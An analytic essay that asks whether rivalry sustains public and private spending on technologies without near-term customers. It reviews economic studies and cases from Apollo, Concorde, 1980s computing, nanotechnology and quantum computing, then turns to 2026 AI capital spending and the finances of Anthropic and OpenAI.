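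The number of countries makes the statistics look more conclusive than they are, because the concentration of power is the same for every country in a given year. There are fewer than 200 yearly values, and many other things changed over the same two centuries. When Milner and Solstad allowed for the spread of democracy, the worldwide effect shrank by about a third. However, they found that changes in power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse, which makes it less likely that new technology was redistributing power.

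Milner and Solstad's study measures an effect of rivalry on the use of technology rather than on research. Sweden bought railway technology that already worked in other countries, and its railways soon carried passengers and freight. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the invention of the 20 technologies they studied. A threatened government may find it cheaper to copy a technology than to invent one.

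Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether government money replaces companies' own research spending or encourages more of it. They used data on industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations, and on individual French companies. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may give more money to industries that were about to expand anyway. The study therefore focused on changes in defence research funding, which governments often make for military reasons.

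When government funding rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5% to 6%, according to the 2019 version of the paper. For example, if a government paid for $1 billion of an industry's research and companies paid for $4 billion, another $100 million from the government would lead companies to add $200 million to $240 million. The extra private research also raised productivity.

This effect comes from the money, whatever the government's reason for spending it, so companies should respond the same way to a defence ministry that funds the same research out of habit. They may also expect the ministry to buy what they develop, in which case demand explains part of the increase. The study still supports one step in the argument about rivalry. If fear of another country leads a government to spend more on defence research, companies will probably spend more on research too, and the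 total increase will be larger than the increase in the government's budget.

Moretti and colleagues also found that government funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. They describe this as an international spillover, and foreign companies may have learned something useful. But those companies may also have been racing because they feared losing customers to subsidised competitors. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show which is responsible.

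Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used the space rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union to study the effects of research money. Comparing regions by how much NASA spent in them would be misleading if NASA had given its contracts to places that were already growing. But the rivalry brought some places a windfall that had little to do with their own prospects. To identify this windfall, Kantor and Whalley combined NASA contractor records with declassified CIA documents. They followed manufacturing in American counties from 1947 to 1992, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

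Research by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related industries. A 2023 draft called the economic effects "meaningful", but the published article calls them "only modest". Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that the gains went mainly to particular industries and regions, with limited evidence of nationwide growth.

Kantor and Whalley treat rivalry as the reason some places received money, and they measure what the money did there. They do not estimate how much the United States would have spent on space without a Soviet competitor. The money's effect on growth does not show how much the race added, because the race could have caused all of the spending or none of it, whether or not growth rose.

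## Earlier technology races that had few customers

In a 1962 recording, President Kennedy came close to saying what the United States would have spent on space without a Soviet rival. The evidence is less direct for supersonic airliners, the computing programmes of the 1980s, nanotechnology and quantum computing. For these, we have to infer from budgets, votes and contracts whether fear of a rival sustained funding.

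### Apollo

In April 1961 Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* NASA had been considering a crewed landing since 1959, so it could quickly answer yes. There were no customers for a trip to the Moon, and taxpayers would have to cover the whole cost.

In November 1962 Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss whether the Apollo programme needed about $400 million more to stay on schedule. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records a disagreement about what the programme was for. Webb wanted to treat the landing as one of several top priorities, alongside the scientific study of space. Kennedy insisted that it came first, because it was "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race".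 He told Webb "I'm not that interested in space", and said he would not favour spending six or seven billion dollars just to find out about it, but would spread that work over five or ten years. He was also willing to let communications and weather satellites wait, although they had obvious users.

Kennedy more or less applied the no-rival test to his own budget when he said that without the Soviet Union he would have spent "reasonable amounts" on space research, at a slower pace. This is strong evidence for the middle version of the claim, since there were no customers and he hardly mentioned future ones. It is also more reliable than a speech, because the public did not hear the recording until August 2001, as NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight* notes. Still, he named defence as another reason for the spending, and he may have played down any interest in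 the science because he was trying to overrule an administrator who disagreed with him.

Even in this race, the government limited what it would pay. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, but NASA had planned for 3,900. McDonnell, which was building the two-man Gemini capsule, wanted to spend $25 million a month, and Webb allowed it $16 million. Webb told Kennedy that the aerospace industry had more capacity than NASA could absorb. He also doubted that the extra money would bring the landing forward by much, although Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, thought it would speed up the schedule. Kennedy put off the decision.

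NASA's budget nevertheless grew very fast, then began to shrink well before anyone reached the Moon. The percentages below come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* and are based on money the government actually spent. The dollar figures, from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, are the amounts Congress authorised NASA to commit each year, not adjusted for inflation.

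| Fiscal year | NASA's share of federal spending | NASA's new budget (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.2% | $1,825 |
| 1963 | 2.3% | $3,673 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | $5,100 |
| 1965 | 4.3% | $5,250 |
| 1966 | 4.4% | $5,175 |
| 1967 | 3.4% | $4,966 |
| 1968 | 2.7% | $4,587 |
| 1969 | 2.3% | $3,991 |

NASA's share of federal spending had nearly halved from its peak by the end of the 1969 fiscal year, three weeks before the first Moon landing, even though the United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to get there.

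Some of this decline was normal for a large engineering project. The Planetary Society explains that costs usually peak before the vehicles fly, because research and development is the most expensive work. Other parts of the federal budget were also growing. Between 1966 and 1969, health and human services rose from 4.2% to 8.4% of federal spending, and the military rose from 42.1% to 44.0% during the Vietnam War.

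The government still wanted to compete with the Soviet Union in space. The Defense Department's space budget rose from $1.57 billion in 1965 to $2.01 billion in 1969, while NASA's fell by about a quarter. A government can evidently cut one programme it justified by a rivalry while spending more on another.

Most Americans were never very enthusiastic about paying for Apollo. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* reports that support for human lunar exploration rose above 50% only once during the programme, in October 1965. In April 1970, less than a year after the first landing, 39% of respondents in a Harris poll thought the landing had been worth the cost and 56% did not, according to The New Atlantis. The president and Congress can apparently fund a race for years without much popular support if they want to win it.

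The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. After six landings, NASA said in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no funding for the following year. Kennedy had chosen a goal that the country could reach, so the programme could end even though the Soviet Union was still a rival. NASA survived, but its share of federal spending stayed between 0.7% and 1.0% from 1975 to 1996.

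Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, has moved more slowly than Apollo and with less money. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost of Apollo up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with a projected $105 billion for Artemis. He attributes the difference to urgency, writing that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win". But Apollo's engineers also had to build almost everything from scratch, so urgency does not explain the whole difference.

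### Supersonic airliners

In the early 1960s, many people in aviation assumed that passengers would soon expect to fly faster than sound. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. The United States entered the race in June 1963. These aircraft were supposed to make money, unlike the Moon landing.

The first supporters of the American supersonic airliner programme were the aircraft industry, the federal aviation agencies and the Air Force, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise the government. They feared that Soviet or Anglo-French domination of the market would hurt American prestige, the balance of payments and one of the country's strongest industries. The last two concerns depended on future sales.

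On June 4, 1963, the airline Pan American announced that it had taken options on six Concordes, and Kennedy announced an American airliner the next day. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* quotes him as saying in private, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle", meaning the French president. But a committee under Vice President Johnson had recommended the project several days before Pan American's announcement, so the news may have hurried Kennedy's speech without changing his decision.

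American diplomats were less sure the race was worth winning. The State Department asked ambassadors in key countries how the project would affect America's image. George Kennan, the ambassador to Yugoslavia, replied that the United States should not seem to be competing for "spectacular but unnecessary material successes", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The department concluded that the United States should build a safe and profitable aircraft without hurrying just to win.

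Eugene Black and Stanley de J. Osborne, whom Kennedy appointed to study the programme's finances, reached a similar conclusion in December 1963. They supported an American airliner but thought it dangerous to tie its schedule to Concorde's. They believed a better aircraft that arrived two or three years after Concorde could still win most of the world market. In economists' models of patent races, whoever finishes first usually wins everything. If Black and Osborne were right, success in the airliner market depended much more on quality than on being first, and spending extra money to be early made little commercial sense.

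The government paid at least 75% of the cost of the American programme, and later 90%. Critics in Congress asked why private investors would not pay for such a promising aircraft. An official at the Federal Aviation Agency replied that the government would recover its money once 300 aircraft had been sold. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 aircraft by 1971, about 40% of the 300 needed.

Those reservations were also weaker evidence of demand than they looked. The airlines had put down $58.5 million in total, or about $480,000 per aircraft, which was a little over 1% of the estimated price after it had climbed to nearly $40 million each. An airline that didn't expect to buy could still reasonably pay that much to avoid being last in line if its competitors went supersonic.

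Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings would swing backwards in flight. Within a year, the aircraft's estimated weight rose from 500,000 pounds to 675,000, and Boeing eventually abandoned the moving wings. Officials had prohibited supersonic airliners from flying at full speed over American land because of the sonic boom, the loud bang they make along their path. This restriction ruled out the transcontinental routes.

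In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding for the supersonic transport, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. The Senate agreed on March 24 by 51 to 46. When supporters tried to revive the project in May, the Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). Several wavering senators had dropped their support after Boeing's chairman said a revival would need new contracts and another $500 million to $1 billion.

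President Nixon had argued that it would cost more to end the programme than to finish the two prototypes. Similar reasoning had favoured finishing the atomic bomb, but it was weaker for an airliner, because finished prototypes would have been worth little unless Boeing went on to build the production aircraft, each of which might have lost money.

Congress therefore gave up while both rivals were ahead and already flying prototypes. Invention & Technology describes the final debates as almost entirely about whether the aircraft made economic sense, although environmental groups had campaigned hard against it. That counts against the strong version of the claim. The March votes are limited evidence, however, because the result would have been reversed if just six House members and three senators had changed sides.

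The American aircraft was meant to be larger and faster than Concorde, and Black and Osborne had thought that starting late was not a serious handicap. This weakens another possible explanation, that the United States stopped because it was too far behind, as a company does in Harris and Vickers's model of a race. Najeeb Halaby, who had run the aviation agency and pressed for the programme in 1963, later said that an American supersonic airliner would have been "a financial disaster for all concerned".

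Britain had come close to the same decision seven years earlier. Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and decided to withdraw from Concorde, but France responded by cutting off diplomatic communication with London. *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), from the British government's history blog, reports that Britain gave in, still unconvinced that Concorde would sell. In 1969 the attorney general told the cabinet there was an even chance of "unacceptable costs" if Britain left the treaty and France sued. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, reminded his colleagues that 16,000 people worked on the aircraft. Half of them were in Bristol, where he had his seat in Parliament.

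A minister confirmed in Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973), so neither government could leave easily. They could therefore keep the project going for years even while both doubted it, because the first to leave would have had to compensate or offend the other. Their commitment to each other seems to have mattered more than their fear of Boeing.

Concorde's most serious competitor withdrew in 1971 for unrelated reasons. If rivalry had been sustaining Concorde's budget, Britain and France should then have slowed down or stopped, but they carried on for another five years, until passengers first flew in 1976. By then Concorde had cost over £1.3 billion, against an original estimate of £70 million.

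The American exit didn't bring Concorde more customers, although in Spencer and Brander's model of subsidised research a company gains sales when its foreign rival does less research. Concorde had almost the whole market to itself, but the 1973 oil crisis had raised the price of fuel, and Concorde burned three and a half times as much per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. British Airways and Air France each took seven aircraft, and no other airline bought any.

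The two national airlines paid about £23 million each for the first nine of these 14 aircraft, according to *Concorde History*. The governments then built five more that nobody wanted and handed them over for £1 or one franc. Building the 16 production aircraft cost £654 million, excluding development, and the governments recovered £278 million of that.

The Soviet Union had even less interest in sales. Its Tu-144, developed with help from stolen blueprints, first flew on December 31, 1968, two months before Concorde. It didn't carry passengers until November 1977, and the government grounded it less than a year later, after an in-flight fire. Invention & Technology argues that all three programmes followed political logic. On this view, the Soviet Union wanted another showy first. Concorde's prestige helped Britain live down the failure of its Comet jetliner and let France follow up the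 success of its Caravelle. The United States already had prestige from Apollo, so it could base its decision on profit. This account is plausible but omits the treaty, which is the best-documented reason Britain stayed in the Concorde programme.

### Computing in the 1980s

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan for machines that would reason with facts and rules. The ministry wanted hardware that could carry out many steps of reasoning at once, and software that would work out what a user wanted and then do it. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) notes that the project had no plans for commercial products. Foreign governments still treated it as a bid to take over the computer industry.

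The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum did much to spread this alarm. He had advised the Japanese planners and praised the project in a speech at its launch in Tokyo. On his return he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a book that Japan could become the dominant industrial power through AI, and that the United States needed a large project of its own. AI research had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s after failing to deliver what its founders had promised. Garvey concludes that Feigenbaum turned to warning of a foreign threat because funders no longer believed the promises.

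Feigenbaum was only part of the reason for the response. European officials had attended the Tokyo conference and drew their own conclusions, according to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. They thought the project might make Japan the world leader in computer products, and that the Japanese government had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research. So they copied the method, and joint research became the standard form of government funding, although companies and universities in different European countries had hardly worked together before.

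The main public programmes were as follows.

| Programme | Period | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey (Britain) | From 1983 | $500 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | From 1984 | $1.5 billion over five years |

The Japanese figure is from Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, and the others are from Garvey. The three Western programmes together had about seven times the budget of the Japanese project that prompted them. They also covered much more, from chip design to the organisation of research, and some of this work would probably have gone ahead anyway. But the difference is large enough to suggest that governments responded to what they imagined Japan was doing rather than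 to its spending.

Thirteen American corporations also set up a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, to compete with Japan. This is one of the few examples from the period in which rivalry led companies to spend their own money on research, but because they pooled the work, no company had to pay for a whole programme itself.

The Japanese project produced working machines, including one with 512 processors, according to the computer museum run by the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ). *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the technical results, including the large gains from running many processors together. But a June 1992 *New York Times* article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer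 industry wanted. The government offered to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners.

The same article blamed Japan's patience. The technical path had looked sensible in 1982, but the computer industry changed direction while the project kept to its plan. A company with customers would probably have noticed sooner, because its sales would have fallen. Long-term public funding protects researchers from investors who give up too early, but it also lets a project continue after it has gone wrong.

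The US Defense Department wanted its Strategic Computing programme to produce intelligent military systems, including tanks that could drive themselves. According to *This week in The History of AI*, the programme met some specific targets but not its overall goals, and the results of Alvey were mixed. The people who received the money could judge success differently. Garvey quotes someone at a conference on the American programme who said that it was "already a success. We've got the money".

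The United States and Britain reduced their funding before Japan's Fifth Generation project ended. In 1987, when the project had five years left, Jacob Schwartz took over the computing office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and cut its AI work sharply. Britain did not renew Alvey on the same scale when it ended in the late 1980s. Funders seem to have lost faith in the technology while they were still worried about Japan. By then, companies had bought and tried expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment in a narrow field, and many were disappointed.

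According to *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020), the contest lasted more than a decade. The Japanese project and Strategic Computing were both planned to last about ten years, so their close end dates, 1992 and 1993, are weak evidence of a connection. Japan's ministry also moved straight to another programme, Real World Computing, although no foreign threat had increased and the Fifth Generation project had found no buyers.

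### Nanotechnology

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. It coordinates American government research on materials and devices measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials science, electronics and medicine, and very little to the assemblers that Drexler imagined. Federal spending on the initiative grew from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

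Other governments increased their spending at a similar rate. Mihail Roco, a National Science Foundation official who helped design the initiative, estimated that government spending on nanotechnology worldwide rose from $432 million in 1997 to about $4 billion in 2005. The United States, Japan and western Europe were spending similar amounts in both years. This pattern would fit either governments matching each other's spending or governments responding independently to new microscopes that made it possible to study and move single atoms.

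Congress had rivals in mind when it put the nanotechnology initiative on a permanent footing in 2003. The law made American "global leadership" one of its goals and required regular outside reviews comparing the country's position with that of others. But officials also talked constantly about customers. The National Science Foundation popularised a forecast that products using nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. Both reasons appeared in the same speeches and the same law, so there is no good way to divide the budget between them.

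US federal spending on nanotechnology fell after 2010, to about $1.5 billion by 2015, roughly a fifth below its peak, while Chinese researchers were overtaking Americans in the number of papers published on the subject. If fear of falling behind had controlled the budget, spending should have risen. General limits on federal spending after 2013 probably explain much of the fall.

Funding never stopped, and by the early 2020s it had returned to nearly $2 billion a year. By then there were customers, but mostly for better versions of things they already bought, such as computer chips, coatings and medicines. The initiative's unusual structure also makes it hard to end. It has no single large project to cancel, and its budget is mainly the sum of what separate agencies say they spend on nanotechnology. A health agency might well have funded the same drug delivery research under a different name,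 so the official total overstates how much spending either rivalry or the initiative added.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems, such as single atoms, to solve certain problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects messages and payments. This gives governments a reason to fund one even without sales. A country may want to read its rival's messages, or at least to know when its own are no longer safe.

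The National Quantum Initiative Act, which became law in the United States in December 2018, authorised about $1.2 billion over five years, with the stated purpose of keeping the country's lead in the field. In 2023, Britain announced £2.5 billion over ten years and India about $730 million over eight. China has published no comparable total. The usual figure of $15 billion is an outside estimate that has circulated for years with little evidence behind it. This is a concern because other countries quote it when they argue for larger budgets, much as American politicians used exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles to argue for more defence spending in the late 1950s.

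The consulting company McKinsey counted about $42 billion in public funding for quantum technology that governments had announced by the end of 2023, including an estimate for China. It estimated the revenue of quantum computing companies at $650 million to $750 million in 2024 and expected more than $1 billion in 2025. If governments spread the $42 billion over ten years, they would spend about six times the companies' 2024 revenue each year, or about four times without the estimate for China. The comparison is rough because the public money also pays for quantum sensors, secure communications and basic physics.

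Quantum computing companies now have some customers. IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers, had revenue of $130 million in 2025, about three times as much as the year before, though part of the increase came from buying other companies. But many of the buyers are public bodies. In early 2025 another company, D-Wave, had the best quarter in its history, mainly because it sold one machine to a publicly funded research centre in Germany. Such sales are near-term demand for D-Wave, but they aren't evidence that quantum computing would survive without government support.

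Private investors have also funded quantum computing research for a long time. D-Wave was founded in 1999 and was still losing money more than 25 years later. IBM and Google have funded their quantum research with profits from their other businesses. The companies watch one another, but each also expects a large market if the machines work. Their spending therefore looks at least as much like a long-term bet on future demand as like a research race.

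### How long the money lasted

| Case | Rival | Who paid | Customers | Duration of the funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Soviet Union | US government | None | About 12 years, but NASA's share of spending peaked after five; ended when the goal was met |
| Supersonic airliners | Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States | Mostly governments | 122 American reservations; 14 Concordes in service | Eight years in the United States; 14 years before Concorde carried passengers |
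| 1980s computing | Japan, as the West saw it | Governments, with some company money | Some for expert systems, few for the Fifth Generation | About ten years, with AI cuts in the United States after four |
| Nanotechnology | Japan, Europe and later China | Governments, then companies too | Many, mostly for improved versions of existing products | More than 20 years; American spending first peaked after about ten |
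| Quantum computing | Mainly China and the United States | Governments and private investors | Few, many of them public bodies | Eight years since the American law, and continuing |

Governments can fund a technology for about a decade before many customers appear. But in most of these cases, the period of rapid growth was much shorter, and later funding often had little to do with a rival. Concorde lasted because of a treaty and thousands of jobs, and the Fifth Generation project lasted because Japan had approved a ten-year plan. Apollo and the American supersonic airliner lost funding while their rivals were still competing.

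Companies were much less willing to continue on their own. Boeing had 122 reservations and two foreign competitors, but it stopped when the government stopped funding the project. Quantum computing is the main exception, and its investors have spent far less than AI companies do now. None of these cases shows how long companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year without the revenue they expect.

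Famous races are also a biased sample. Suppose that 100 technologies attract rivals but no customers. Ten of them keep their funding for ten years, and the other 90 lose it after two. Funding lasts 2.8 years on average, but historians will write mostly about the ten, and their readers will think that such races usually last a decade. The forgotten cases would include many of the inventions that ran out of money in the "valley of death" despite a competitor's interest.

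## AI spending and AI demand in 2026

Unlike the Moon programme in 1969, AI had many paying customers by 2026. Two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of that year. AI is therefore no longer a case of research without near-term demand. However, the companies building its data centres are spending far more than those customers pay, and much of this spending therefore still depends on expected demand, fear of rivals, or both.

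### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend about 80% more in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

| Company | Planned capital expenditure for 2026 |
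|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Together | Up to $740 billion |

Alphabet initially planned to spend up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, and both raised their plans during the year. Some of the spending by technology companies has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses.

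The companies have promised to spend much more in later years. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion of commitments by late October at these four companies and Oracle, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items. It treats rent due in 2050 the same as chips due next month, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any single year. Adding it to capital expenditure would also count some money twice, because a promise to buy chips becomes capital expenditure when the company pays for them.

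OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months and would reach $50 billion if its fourth quarter matched its third. Their combined revenue would be about $85 billion, between a ninth and an eighth of what the four big companies plan to spend. Comparing one year's revenue with that spending is a little unfair, because data centres last for years. If everything the four companies bought lasted five years, one year's share of the cost would be $148 billion. They also rent computing power to many other customers and use AI in their own products. But the two developers spend part of their revenue on salaries and other costs, so only some of it helps to pay for the data centres.

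### How Anthropic's customers overtook its computing bill

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. This cash flow does not subtract capital expenditure, so it is not free cash flow.

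Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of it, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on financing such as convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid no money out. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million.

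The computing bill is a better guide to who pays than either loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Relative to revenue, this spending fell from about two dollars per dollar of revenue to 55 cents. Investors had to pay much of the bill in 2025, but a year later customers paid more than enough to cover it.

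The early investors may have expected these customers or feared that a rival would win the race. Anthropic's growth shows that betting on demand could have been sensible, but it does not show which reason they had. Investors who made the same bet on less successful companies get much less attention.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown, which also suggests that they aren't mainly taking customers from each other. In the two-firm game, by contrast, rivalry leads both firms to spend more without increasing their combined sales.

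| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

The first-quarter figures are calculated from Anthropic's half-year total and OpenAI's 18% growth in the second quarter. Combined revenue rose about 2.6 times in six months. This increase is good evidence that the market is growing, although the two companies could also have taken customers from other developers.

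There is also some sign of business stealing. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's rose to almost 50% after it released new models and cut prices aggressively. But Anthropic still added more revenue than OpenAI that quarter, so most of OpenAI's gain need not have come at Anthropic's expense.

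The two companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100, while OpenAI, for some of these sales, counts only its $80 share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the difference could be large. It affects comparisons between the companies much more than either one's measured growth.

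### OpenAI's losses and its flat revenue

Published figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss range from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion. The lower figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay for employees, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *OpenAI's quarterly revenue surges nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still widening* (2026).

| Measure | What it covers | OpenAI's figure |
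|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating loss | Operating costs minus revenue, without pay in shares | $10.9 billion, third quarter |
| Operating loss | The same, with pay in shares | $13.5 billion, third quarter |
| Cash burn | Cash paid out minus cash received | $45 billion, expected for 2026 |

Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders because it dilutes their stake, but it uses no cash. A company may pay for equipment at once, while its accountants spread the cost over several years. Cash burn is therefore the best measure of how long OpenAI can continue without new investors, and the full operating loss is the fairest figure to compare with Anthropic's $567 million for the same quarter.

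By the adjusted measure, OpenAI's loss grew by $800 million from the second quarter to the third, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI still comes much closer than Anthropic to fitting the middle version of the claim, in which a company spends far more than its customers would support.

OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 is about 80% more than it had forecast, and it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that a July company presentation projected total free cash flow of minus $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. This shortfall is more than twice the $130 billion OpenAI reportedly holds, so its plan works only if investors keep providing money.

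The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Forlini, who gives the fullest account of the report, explains that annualized revenue usually means the revenue of a short period extended to a year. A company that earned $4.2 billion in November, for example, would report about $50 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore describes the figure as a mix of income from current subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products, which would make it partly a forecast.

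If OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat at $50 billion through the fourth quarter, its quarterly revenue would still rise 25% from the third quarter, to $12.5 billion, because much of the third quarter's growth came towards its end. Adding that to revenue from the first three quarters gives almost exactly the $35 billion the company expects for 2026.

OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is harder to reach. The company expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, which would require annualized revenue to average about twice the November level over the year. The *Journal*'s sources said customers had not been increasing their spending. OpenAI replied that it was still in the very early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential. It pointed to advertising, cybersecurity products and its business customers, whose annualized spending had doubled in the third quarter.

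OpenAI has spent more than it planned and sold less, which is what one would expect if fear of rivals sustained the budget. But OpenAI still forecasts enough growth to justify the spending, and if its managers believe the forecast, expected demand explains the spending equally well. Outsiders have some reason to be careful with OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion OpenAI gave in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Different methods of calculation might explain the gap, but a company that needs money can also exaggerate customer demand as easily as the threat from rivals.

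### Serving customers and training later models

Compute used to serve customers is a direct response to near-term demand, unlike compute used to develop later models. Anthropic is the only frontier developer whose published accounts give a reasonable idea of the split between the two.

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a consistent figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers, which leaves about $6.5 billion for research. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the research computing cost, but that is more than the entire computing bill, so it probably includes other research expenses.

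Without the $6.5 billion, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $5.8 billion that half-year instead of a $0.7 billion loss. It could have made money by selling the models it already had, but it used more than twice as much compute for research as for serving customers.

The profit would not have lasted long, because customers leave older models quickly when better ones appear. Some of the research is therefore closer to maintenance than to a bet on a distant market. Anthropic's research budget fits a company that spends to keep up with its rivals and has customers to fund that spending, but it also fits one that expects a much larger market for its later models. The split between the two uses of compute cannot show how much each reason matters.

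OpenAI has published no comparable split, and the big cloud companies, whose servers do both jobs, can't easily provide one.

### Long promises and short orders

Anthropic has promised to pay for compute much further ahead than its customers have promised to pay for AI. Published totals of its compute commitments differ because they cover different contracts and because Anthropic kept signing new ones. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of its filing listed at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the October filing gave $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn also counted chip leases and reached a total of as much as $750 billion. The November amendment gave $895 billion.

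Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or must pay it regardless of usage. But about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and at the end of June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. The company has been offering discounts on multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would turn some expected demand into near-term demand.

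If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, or $68 billion a year, the $518 billion spread over ten years would take up roughly three quarters of it, at about $52 billion a year. The $895 billion would exceed it, at about $90 billion a year. Some of the contracts are much shorter than ten years, so annual payments could be higher in the next few years. Anthropic tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

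These contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic expects demand to grow, since no company would sign them to serve only its present customers. But they also protect it from rivals in the market for chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute while competing with it, and Anthropic warns that they might put their own needs first. A developer that waited for firm orders from customers might find that a competitor had already taken the capacity. Expected demand and competition for chips are therefore both reasons to buy early, and the filing supports both explanations.

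### Demand from other AI companies

Christopher Wood of Jefferies attributed about half of the big cloud companies' $2.34 trillion in unfilled orders to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the published contracts make a large share plausible. The September draft alone lists Anthropic commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, together about 11% of the $2.34 trillion.

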